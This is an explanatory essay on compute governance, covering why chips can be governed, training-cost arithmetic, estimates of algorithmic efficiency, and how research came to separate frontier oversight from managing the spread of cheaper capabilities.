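# Frontier Oversight and Proliferation Management as Separate Problems in Compute Governance

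## Training compute and why it can be governed

Compute governance is the use of computing power, or "compute", to influence the development of artificial intelligence. Developers build modern AI models by running enormous calculations on specialised chips, so a government that can count those chips, ration them or cut off access to them has some influence over who builds what. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and several countries pay for computing time for academics. Other proposals have not been implemented.

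Researchers now divide compute governance into two problems. Frontier oversight concerns the most capable models at a given time (the frontier), which few organisations can build because they require vast amounts of compute. Proliferation management concerns dangerous capabilities that many people can obtain, either because they have become cheap to reproduce or because someone has released, copied or stolen a model that has them. Controlling chips helps governments oversee the frontier but does little to contain capabilities that have already spread. The reason lies in what goes into a model and which of those inputs a government can withhold.

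### What a training run takes

In training, a developer produces a model by running a learning algorithm over a huge body of text, images or other data. The algorithm gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. Inference is the use of the finished model. For example, when someone types a question, a computer applies the weights, which are now fixed, to produce a reply.

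Training arrives as one great block of work. A single copy of the finished model needs far less, perhaps a few dozen chips by the estimate of Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a long paper that lays out the case for governing compute. Inference becomes expensive in bulk. OpenAI, with around a billion users, split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and training on one side and inference on the other, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a non-profit institute that keeps public records of AI models, chips and data centres.)

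The unit for all this is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. A total in FLOP gives the size of a job, as kilometres give the length of a journey. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, gives the speed of a chip. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that still serves as the common yardstick, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision usual in training. Epoch AI turns the size of a training run into money with a short formula:

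cost = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip sustains in practice, and it is below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours, so everything before the price is a number of chip-hours. A developer can supply those with many chips for a short time or fewer chips for longer. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 70 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to $140 million. A hundred thousand chips would finish the run in a month, while ten thousand would need nearly ten months, by which time the model might well be out of date. Developers have increased both the number of chips and the length of runs, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer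 runs.

The largest training run on public record produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5×10^26 FLOP and cost $490 million. It reached the cost estimate both by multiplying the chip-hours by a rental price of around $2 and by adding depreciation on purchased chips to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about what 28,000 American homes use in a year.

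Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so we would expect a run several times the size of Grok 4's by now, but none is on record. Perhaps companies have held back from larger single runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes them putting a great deal of compute into experiments to find out which training methods work before they commit to a long run. Larger runs may also have gone unrecorded, because outsiders can estimate a model's training compute only when its developer discloses enough information. The figure for Grok 4 is therefore best read as a lower bound on the largest run so far.

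The final training run is a small part of the total cost. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, including experiments. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Anthropic's filing for its share offering covers a longer period and is the source of the figure in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

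Very few organisations can pay such sums. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to computing capacity equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million and SpaceXAI, now the home of Grok, 0.6 million. The error ranges are wide, and DeepMind may have been ahead. Ownership is in one respect even more concentrated, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at that date, according to Epoch AI. A regulator monitoring most frontier training outside China would have to deal with perhaps ten companies.

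### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that compute can be governed because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain, a combination they found in no other ingredient of AI. Expense alone would not make it governable. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in how governments regulate AI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues called suspicion about that interest healthy in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their own summary of the paper. The claims about the four properties are fairly easy to check against later events.

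Large training runs are easy to detect because they need large buildings. When the paper appeared, the biggest AI clusters drew some tens of megawatts. A site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, now has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested how much an analyst can see from orbit. Commercial images with a resolution of 50 centimetres show data halls, electrical substations, backup generators and cooling-tower fans, and a series of images shows how fast construction is going. In its two case studies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, the images did not always match the companies' announcements.

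Satellites cannot see the chips inside a building, so analysts have to infer a data centre's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates a Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents by combining satellite images with a model of its cooling equipment, company disclosures and the likely supply of chips. Sastry and colleagues conceded that an owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. More importantly, they conceded that finding a data centre does not reveal which models its customers are training there.

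Compute is excludable because chips are physical, so whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user. While one customer's job occupies the chip, nobody else can use that capacity. Once a researcher publishes an algorithm, however, anyone can download a copy without depriving the author of the original, and taking down the web page does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Data sets are just as hard to control once published, and so are trained models, which are files of numbers.

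Exclusion from chips is also imperfect. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. This is a serious failure, but it differs from the RSA case because smugglers have to buy, ship and house every chip, and each chip they smuggle adds only one to the supply.

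Quantity is the most straightforward of the four. An inspector can count chips and multiply by their speed, which nobody can do for a research team's talent. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the arrangements of the European Union, the United States and Britain and found that all three relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

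The AI chip industry is unusually concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, and on high-speed memory that comes mostly from three suppliers. Nvidia's designs account for about two-thirds of the AI computing capacity in use. A government that has the cooperation of two or three of these firms can influence supply everywhere. Newcomers cannot quickly replace them, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Of the properties that make compute governable, this concentration is also the most likely to fade. After American export controls cut off its access to TSMC, Huawei built up a separate manufacturing chain, and it supplied about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. Ansari warns that the industry may not stay concentrated for the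 years it would take to engineer the more ambitious hardware controls.

Sastry and colleagues rated the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
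| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Few organisations can make a frontier model, but once it exists it is hard to detect and easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to act during development as well as use, while the model still depends on a large and visible cluster. Governments usually regulate the harmful use of a product and leave its manufacture alone, but Sastry and colleagues argued that a regulator cannot find every use of AI, because a copy runs on modest hardware, thieves can take weights that a developer meant to keep private, and the harm may spread well beyond the computer where it started. For example, someone could use a model to design a pathogen and then share the design.

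### Seeing, steering and stopping

What could a government do with this hold over chips? Sastry and colleagues describe three uses, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is building and running advanced AI. Most developers rent their chips, so cloud providers are well placed to supply this information. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments require these providers to identify their largest customers and report very large jobs, much as banks must identify their clients. Providers could do this without reading customers' code, because they already know how many chips each customer uses and for how long. The pattern of network traffic is also a good indication of what the chips are used for, since a cluster that serves users constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site.

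Allocation means changing who gets compute and for what. The United States and Britain have each set up a public "AI research resource" that gives academics computing time they could not otherwise afford. The aim is to narrow the gap between universities and companies, so that more people outside industry can study large models and check the makers' claims about them.

Enforcement is the ability to respond when someone breaks the rules, or to make breaking them impossible. One proposal would limit the connections between chips. A frontier training run spreads a single calculation over thousands of chips, which must exchange intermediate results at high speed. If manufacturers built chips that could form fast connections with only a few others, buyers could still use them for modest jobs but would struggle to assemble them into a cluster for frontier training. Exporters could then sell these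 chips to countries they now refuse to supply. Nobody made such a chip when Heim and colleagues described the idea.

### The assumption about risk

All three uses depend on the assumption that the worst dangers come from the models that take the most compute to train. There is decent evidence for a connection. Researchers have found that a model's performance on its training task improves along regular curves, called "scaling laws", as compute grows. The compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years because developers kept getting better models for their money. But the curves describe performance on the training task, such as predicting the next word, and they predict particular skills, including dangerous ones, less reliably.

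Models trained with more compute are usually more capable, but there are exceptions. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, surpassed human experts with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 required. Conversely, Transformer reports that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than models trained on less data. Capability is also only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

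Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exempt small-scale computing from controls altogether, even though some dangerous models could be trained with little compute. A rule strict enough to stop a dangerous model of AlphaFold's size would also cover the many harmless models of that size, and it would require intrusive monitoring of ordinary researchers and firms.

A more general problem for the assumption is that the compute needed for any given capability shrinks as chips and algorithms improve, which eventually affects every model. Heim and colleagues accept that as the amount of compute falls, it becomes harder to detect and to withhold. A capability that once required a hundred thousand chips in a building visible from space may later require only a few racks in a rented room and be just as dangerous.

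## Why a capability gets cheaper while the leaders stay ahead

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took at least $4.6 million of computing, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. The leading developers stayed ahead because they used the same improvements to build something better. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains both the falling costs and the leaders' continued advantage with a small mathematical model, adapted from a 2020 paper by Aaron Tucker and colleagues about AI that needs less data. The 2023 paper appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2025.

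### One improvement, two effects

A developer spends i dollars on compute for a training run. Chips convert the dollars into a budget of b operations, and algorithms convert the operations into performance, p. If f_h stands for the conversion by hardware and f_a for the conversion by algorithms, then:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

The combined function, f_c, is compute efficiency, or how much performance a dollar of training compute buys. Performance here is measured directly, for example as accuracy on a test set, while a capability is a looser and more practical notion, such as writing working software. Pilz and colleagues assume that a developer gains a capability when its model passes some level of performance, and that the developer has enough training data.

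Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so both functions rise over time. Writing t for the year, it follows that for any sum of money:

f_c^(t+1)(i) > f_c^t(i)

With spending fixed, this inequality is the performance effect, meaning that the same money buys a better model next year. The access effect appears when performance is fixed instead. If a developer must spend i* to reach some standard p* this year, the same sum will buy more than p* next year. Since less money buys less performance, the developer can then cut its spending until performance falls back to p*, reaching the old standard for less than i*. On a graph of performance against spending, the whole curve has shifted, and the shift can be described as either upward or leftward. Any improvement that everyone can use and that makes an old capability cheaper therefore also raises what the richest developer can build.

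Pilz and colleagues describe three actors trying to reach a "Capability X". The first is a large investor that spends heavily to advance the frontier, the second is a secondary actor, such as a company that trains models for its own products, and the third is an individual or small academic group with very little to spend. At first, none of them can reach X. After one round of improvements, the large investor reaches it alone, much as OpenAI did when GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, showed new abilities in mathematics and coding. After a second round the secondary actor can afford X, and after a third the individual can too. By then the large investor is well past X and may have found a Capability Y.

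Actors with larger budgets reach a capability first, and efficiency affects only when each actor reaches it. This applies to harmful capabilities as well as useful ones, so Pilz and colleagues wanted governments to watch the large investors closely and act before everyone else reaches the same capabilities. Governments may have less time than it seems, because a developer that does not test for a dangerous capability may unknowingly release a model that has one.

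### A worked example

Suppose that Capability X costs $100 million today. Better algorithms cut the compute it needs by a factor of 3 each year, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, which is a factor of about 1.41 a year. Together they cut the cost by 3 × 1.41, or about 4.2 times a year. The cost reaches $1 million when 4.2^t equals 100:

t = ln 100 ÷ ln 4.24 ≈ 3.2 years

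An individual with $10,000 has to wait twice as long, about 6.4 years.

Meanwhile, a leader that keeps spending $100 million has 100 times its original effective compute after those 3.2 years. Effective compute is the compute a developer would need to get the same result with the old algorithms, and here it also counts the operations gained from cheaper chips. The developer with $1 million has just reached the leader's starting point, so the leader is still 100 times ahead, the same ratio as between their budgets.

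The rate of algorithmic progress matters more than almost anything else in the example. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that published estimates range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. At 60, the cost of X falls by a factor of about 85 per year and reaches $1 million in just over a year, and the individual has X in two years.

### How fast the cost falls

The rate for chips, which comes from a study of processors sold between 2006 and 2021, is the easier one to check. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* compares a Google device that rented for $8 an hour in 2019 with an H100 that rented for $3.44 in 2024, and finds that a dollar bought about 11 times as many operations, or 1.6 times as many each year. However, the comparison uses a speed of nearly 2×10^15 FLOP/s for the H100, about double its peak at the precision usual in training. With the lower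 speed, the gain is about 5.5 times in five years, or 1.4 times a year, so the older study's rate still looks about right.

Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. The usual figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They studied models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text. They left out post-training, in which developers refine the model with worked examples, feedback and practice problems. Ho gave a higher estimate for all training together in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI. His best guess was 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

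Part of the reason for the move is Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study that Google DeepMind paid for. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, are awkward for measuring long trends because models soon score near 100 per cent on them. Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale by fitting one equation to 1,324 scores:

score = σ(α(C − D))

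C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. With a capability number for every model, the researchers could compare how much compute equally capable models needed in different years. They estimated with their main method that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 6 a year. A different regression on the same data gave a factor of 20, and comparing models directly gave 10, with individual comparisons ranging from 2 to 400.

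The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for international limits on AI training. For each of about a dozen capability levels, Scher took the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and drew a line through them. Some of the lines rest on only two models, and the slopes range from 2× to 30,000× per year. Their median is 16×, and a weighted average is 57×, which Scher rounds up. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with a range of 2× to 200×.

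One critic replied that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable, and suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, had inflated them. When Scher reran the numbers without those two models, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic conceded that point but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks. Yet the critic's own forecast for one recent DeepSeek model was close to Scher's median. The critic expected someone to match that model within a year using about a thirteenth of the compute.

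Experiments with small models give far lower rates. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each period between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better data contributed a factor of 12 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. Gundlach found a factor of 1.61 a year using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set standard as fast as possible. The contest fixes the data, so this figure excludes gains from better data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger contributor.

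| Estimate | What it covers | Algorithmic gain per year | Wait from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, public recipes and data | 1.57 | 5.8 years |
| Gundlach | Small models, fixed data | 1.61 | 5.6 years |
| Ho's 2024 paper | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 3.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 2.2 years |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training | 10 | 1.7 years |
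| Scher, median | Catching up with an existing model | 16 | 1.5 years |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up with an existing model | 60 | 1.0 years |

Competent people disagree by a factor of nearly 40 partly because the data are bad, since researchers can estimate training compute for only a few models. The statistics also need assumptions that are plainly false. For example, Ho's 2024 paper assumes that every developer in a given year is equally efficient. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that this could make the estimate up to nine times too high, and Ho calls the objection potentially devastating.

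Estimates of "algorithmic progress" also measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at about 3 times a year, but measures the price of running a finished model, so the estimate does not confirm the older figure even though the numbers match. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating such matching numbers as independent support for one another.

Scher measures catching up, and followers have help that the leader did not have. The most important help is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of a Google language model called BERT with 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute Google used for BERT itself.

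Distillation makes an old capability cheaper but doesn't help the leader, which has no better model to copy. Epoch AI describes it as producing mostly an access effect. If shortcuts like this account for much of the factor of 60 in the worked example, a leader with constant spending gets far less than 85 times more effective compute each year, and its followers partly catch up.

For dangerous capabilities, the rate of catching up matters most, because a person who wants such a capability will take any available shortcut. The small-model experiments exclude most of these shortcuts, so a wait of three years is better treated as a slow case than as a central estimate. The data are poor, however, and three years could still prove right.

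### Rising budgets, trade secrets and ceilings

Pilz and colleagues relaxed the assumptions of their simple version one by one. The least realistic assumption is that spending stays constant. Investment in AI rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the leaders' spending has grown faster since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

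If the leader in the example triples its budget every year, after 3.2 years it has about 3,300 times its original effective compute, rather than the 100 times it would have with a constant budget, and its lead over the developer with $1 million has grown by a factor of 33. The real leaders have probably gained less than that in single training runs, since company totals include much more than one run and Grok 4's run is still the largest on record. The growth also can't last, because after another 3.2 years the leader would be spending over $100 billion on one model.

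Epoch AI points out that, as algorithms have improved, developers have so far spent more on AI compute instead of saving the money. Spending rose more than a thousandfold because each dollar of training bought more. As a precedent for this trend ending, Epoch AI cites American spending on computers, which climbed to about 1 per cent of GDP by 2000 and then fell back as the market became saturated. Leading developers would have a similar reason to stop increasing their spending if better models ceased to earn more.

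The assumption that all developers have equal access to improvements has also become less accurate. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, such advances now spread mainly when employees change companies or a rival discovers the same thing independently. Google, Amazon and Meta also design their own chips, which their internal teams probably get earlier and more cheaply. If a company keeps a cost-saving improvement secret for a year, everyone else gets it a year later, which also delays their access to Capability X. However, an individual who downloads a released model, or steals one, can get the capability without paying for training or waiting for it to become cheaper.

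Some capabilities have a performance ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, and no amount of spending would usefully improve on that. The task itself can also set the ceiling. A voice control that has to recognise only twenty commands gains nothing from a larger vocabulary. Once the leader reaches a ceiling, the performance effect stops improving its results, but the access effect continues and everyone else catches up.

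When people compete directly, however, a small advantage can be worth a great deal. A trading program slightly faster than its rivals may take nearly all the profit.

### Will the meek inherit?

AI in general has shown no obvious ceiling so far, but steadily diminishing returns could have much the same effect as a ceiling. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that they will. "Meek" models are those that a developer trains or runs on a small budget.

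The argument uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A well-known scaling law relates it to training compute, C:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No model can get its loss below 1.7, because human writing is partly unpredictable. Halving the part of the loss above 1.7 takes nearly 90 times as much compute.

Now take two developers who both start with $1,000, or about 10^20 operations. For both of them chips improve 1.4 times a year and algorithms 2.8 times, which together makes 3.92. The meek developer never raises its budget. The leader multiplies its own by 3.57 every year, so its effective compute grows about 14 times a year. After t years the difference in loss is:

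gap = 1070 × (3.92^t × 10^20)^(−0.155) − 1070 × (14^t × 10^20)^(−0.155)

The gap in loss starts at zero and peaks after about 3.3 years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much and its loss is 0.20 lower. After ten years the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but the gap has shrunk to 0.09 because both models are so close to the loss floor that neither can improve much.

The count of years starts when the small budget was enough for the best model of the day, which for $1,000 was 2017. The timing of the peak also depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponent researchers used before 2022, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

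The evidence is mixed, as Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson admit. Commercial models that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) have come much closer to the best available. This shows convergence in what people can buy, but it is weak evidence of what a small developer can train. For training, the researchers had to use the number of parameters in open models as a rough stand-in for compute, and by that measure the gap looked constant or even growing.

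The argument also depends on loss being a good measure of what people care about. Small differences in accuracy at each step compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99 times in 100 will finish a fifty-step task about 60 per cent of the time, while one that gets 95 in 100 right will finish it about 8 per cent of the time. When Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson extended their calculation to tasks with several steps, they likewise found that the leader's advantage lasted longer.

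The Meek Models paper also leaves open whether its result applies to models that learn by trial and error or from text that other models wrote. The floor of 1.7 comes from imitating people, and a model that learns by practising can become better than people. This is a large exception today. In September 2026, Patel and Han credited such training with many of the gains of the previous two years. For now, the paper's argument seems strongest for bounded skills that many people already have, and weakest for long tasks, contests, and anything humans can't do.

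### Improvements that need scale

The calculation assumes that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms. The best evidence against this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed the main innovations of the past decade from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, far below the factor of 22,000 that Ho's 2024 paper had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

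Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes with two designs, the transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models, and the LSTM, which preceded it. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest standard and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, about 10^22 operations, they estimated that eleven years of innovations had together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. For a developer with only 10^16 operations, the same research reduced it by a factor of about 20, which is less than the developer gained from cheaper chips.

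The large estimate for 2023 warrants caution because it extrapolates the LSTM results across five orders of magnitude. The biggest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar view by sorting innovations into two groups. Compute-independent innovations, such as layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, help at any scale. Three of these together made a small model about 3.5 times more efficient. Compute-dependent innovations help mainly in large models and can harm small ones. This group includes "mixture of experts", in which only part of a large network works on each word, and the transformer, which the paper credits with a gain of 20 to 50 times. Sanderson and colleagues sorted the innovations mostly from published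 results, because they could afford to train only small models.

Leaders may gain more from each important discovery than anyone else. They are also more likely to make such discoveries, because an idea that looks useless in a small model may work only in a large one. Josephson (2025) concludes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that access to large-scale compute is a considerable advantage in research as well as in training.

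This delays the convergence that the Meek Models calculation predicts, but does not prevent it. Suppose the meek developer's algorithms improve by a factor of only 1.6 a year, roughly the rate in the small-model experiments, while the leader's still improve by a factor of 2.8. The gap in loss then peaks at 0.35 after about four years, instead of at 0.20 after three. After ten years it is 0.23 instead of 0.09, and shrinking.

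The effect on Capability X is less even. These innovations save the most where a capability takes a great deal of compute, as it does at the frontier, so a new innovation can suddenly cut the cost from $100 million to $10 million. Each further innovation of this kind saves less as the cost falls. The secondary actor may therefore get Capability X about when the simple model predicts, or sooner, while the individual may wait much longer unless someone releases a model that has it.

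## How research agendas came to separate the two problems

The first work to describe the access and performance effects was about data rather than compute, and it focused mainly on competition between companies. Over the next four years, other researchers applied the same reasoning to compute, then to dangerous capabilities, and finally to what governments should do about them.

### From data to compute

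In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), working at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), asked what would happen if AI systems needed less data to learn. They argued that small companies would be able to build things that had been beyond them, but that large companies might profit more from the same improvement. The big technology companies, which held so much of the data, would therefore not necessarily lose their advantage. For example, software that makes people use a product 5 per cent more is worth more to a company with a billion users than to one with a thousand.

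Large companies can also profit from improving a system that is already nearly perfect. Raising its accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases the average number of tasks it completes before its first error from 99 to 999.

The paper's discussion of misuse is short, but later agendas took more from it than from the economics. Tucker and colleagues worried about fake videos of real people because making them took so little data. One recent system needed only 32 frames of video, and the technique would have been much less disruptive if it had needed thousands of hours. Yet wider access does not always mean more harm, because defenders get access too. A program that finds security flaws can help a criminal, but it can also help a company fix its software before release. The net effect depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence, how quickly people adopt the defences, and whether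 attackers or defenders gain more from each improvement.

To judge the danger, a government that accepted this reasoning had to know both how many people had a capability and what everyone else could do to protect themselves. Tucker and colleagues wanted more research, particularly on how performance rises with data and how much a given level of performance is worth to its owner. They did not propose any rules for governments.

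Lennart Heim, who later co-wrote both main papers on governing compute, began with measurement. Heim's 2021 series of posts, *Transformative AI and Compute*, ends with a list of questions jotted down along the way, which Heim warned were "not a research agenda or anything close to it". Heim wanted newer figures on how quickly algorithms were reducing the compute needed for a given result, and figures for tasks other than the standard image test. One of the questions marked as most important was how much of the growth in training compute came from better hardware and how much from higher spending. Growth that came mostly from hardware could continue for longer, because spending has to stop growing at some point, perhaps at around 1 per cent of GDP.

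Other questions on the list were about control. Heim asked whether someone could turn off chips remotely or build in a mechanism that destroys them, and whether an attacker could use security flaws in processors to take over other people's compute. Heim also asked whether developers could split a training run between several data centres, and how fast the connections would have to be. A regulator who relies on finding very large data centres needs to know the answer.

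Ben Cottier instead studied models that had already spread. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a project at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, consisted mainly of case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models. Cottier counted theft, leaks, open publication and replication as forms of diffusion. According to Rethink Priorities' page on Cottier, one post in the series discusses the finding that such models had become much easier to obtain and run than to develop.

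Cottier also left open questions that went beyond cost. In *Questions for further investigation of AI diffusion*, Cottier (2022) asked how diffusion would change the behaviour of large companies, start-ups and government laboratories, and what would happen if someone leaked, stole or extorted a model. But at this stage Cottier still treated compute mainly as a way to limit diffusion. In *Implications of large language model diffusion for AI governance*, Cottier (2022) put compute first among the inputs to restrict, followed by data and algorithmic insights, and expected rising training costs to make future models harder to replicate.

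### "The compute governance era"

In June 2023 Heim, who was working on compute governance at GovAI, gave a three-hour interview to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit. The interview was titled *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). Heim wanted compute controls but said they were "not self-sufficient" and that governments would always have to combine them with something else.

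Heim said the main weakness of compute governance is that it works for governing AI only while capable systems need a lot of compute. Heim estimated that fewer than ten data centres in the world could train a model like GPT-4 at the time. If someone invented a "transformer 2.0" that let people train such a model on a smartphone, controlling data centres would achieve very little.

Rob Wiblin, the host, raised another weakness. People use chips for many things besides AI, so a rule about chips might interfere with a lot of harmless computing. Heim agreed that compute was a blunt tool, but pointed out that frontier training uses specialised chips, probably less than 1 per cent of all chips made. Sastry and colleagues later reported that in 2022 AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 chips of every kind. Heim's answer is a good one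 as long as specialised chips are necessary, but it gets weaker as ordinary chips become good enough.

Wiblin then asked when an individual would be able to train GPT-4 for $100,000. OpenAI's chief executive had put the original cost at over $100 million, so the price had to fall by a factor of 1,000. Heim assumed that algorithms would halve the compute needed every year and that a dollar would buy twice as much compute every two years. Together these make training about 2.8 times cheaper each year:

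t = ln 1,000 ÷ ln 2.83 ≈ 6.6 years

Heim rounded this up to seven or eight years. The assumed rate of algorithmic progress came from image recognition, because nobody had good figures for language models, and it now looks slow. The wait falls to 4.8 years with the older estimate for language models, a factor of 3 a year, and to 2.6 years with Epoch AI's best guess of 10 a year, in which case it would have ended around the beginning of 2026.

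Heim expected the real wait to be longer than calculated, because new ideas might become harder to find and the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods. Memory was also improving more slowly than processing speed. The large models of 2023 took up between half a terabyte and a terabyte, while a single AI chip held 40 to 80 gigabytes, so an individual might have enough processing power to run a model but too little memory to hold it.

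Wiblin was not reassured, because when costs fall exponentially, an obstacle that makes training four times harder delays proliferation by only a year or two. Many organisations could also spend $1 million or $10 million, so they would not have to wait for the price to fall to $100,000. Wiblin concluded that governments could restrict access to a model of any given ability for perhaps "a five- or 10-year era". After that they would have to control hardware much more tightly, put it all in a few closely watched places, or accept that the capability would spread and hope to have made it safe by then.

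To protect people after that, Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs", run by governments or large companies, that would watch the internet and stop attacks by weaker models. They would have to act too quickly for humans to take part. Heim thought defence might be more manual, and that most people would not want to do harm with the AI they could get. But Heim had no worked-out alternative, and thought no policy could be expected to stop access forever.

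Heim's optimism rested on the performance effect. Heim told Wiblin that listeners should read the 2020 paper on data efficiency and replace the word "data" with "compute". If the leaders stay ahead, a government can regulate them and use their systems to protect everyone else. That protection depends on whether one expensive GPT-5 can defend against all the GPT-4s that other people will have. Heim called this an interesting research question and did not claim to know the answer.

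### A division of labour

Heim made the replacement later that year with Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown. In the discussion at the end of their paper on compute efficiency, they treated frontier oversight and proliferation management as separate tasks for governments.

At the frontier, the task is to oversee the developers that invest the most in compute. Since these developers reach new capabilities first, Pilz and colleagues want governments to make them test for dangerous capabilities and assess the risks. They would not leave this to the companies, whose commercial interests may conflict with preventing the worst harms. Large clusters also determine how many copies of a model a developer can run, so a government that oversees the clusters can intervene after training too. Cloud companies have cut off customers before, as when Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler after the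 attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

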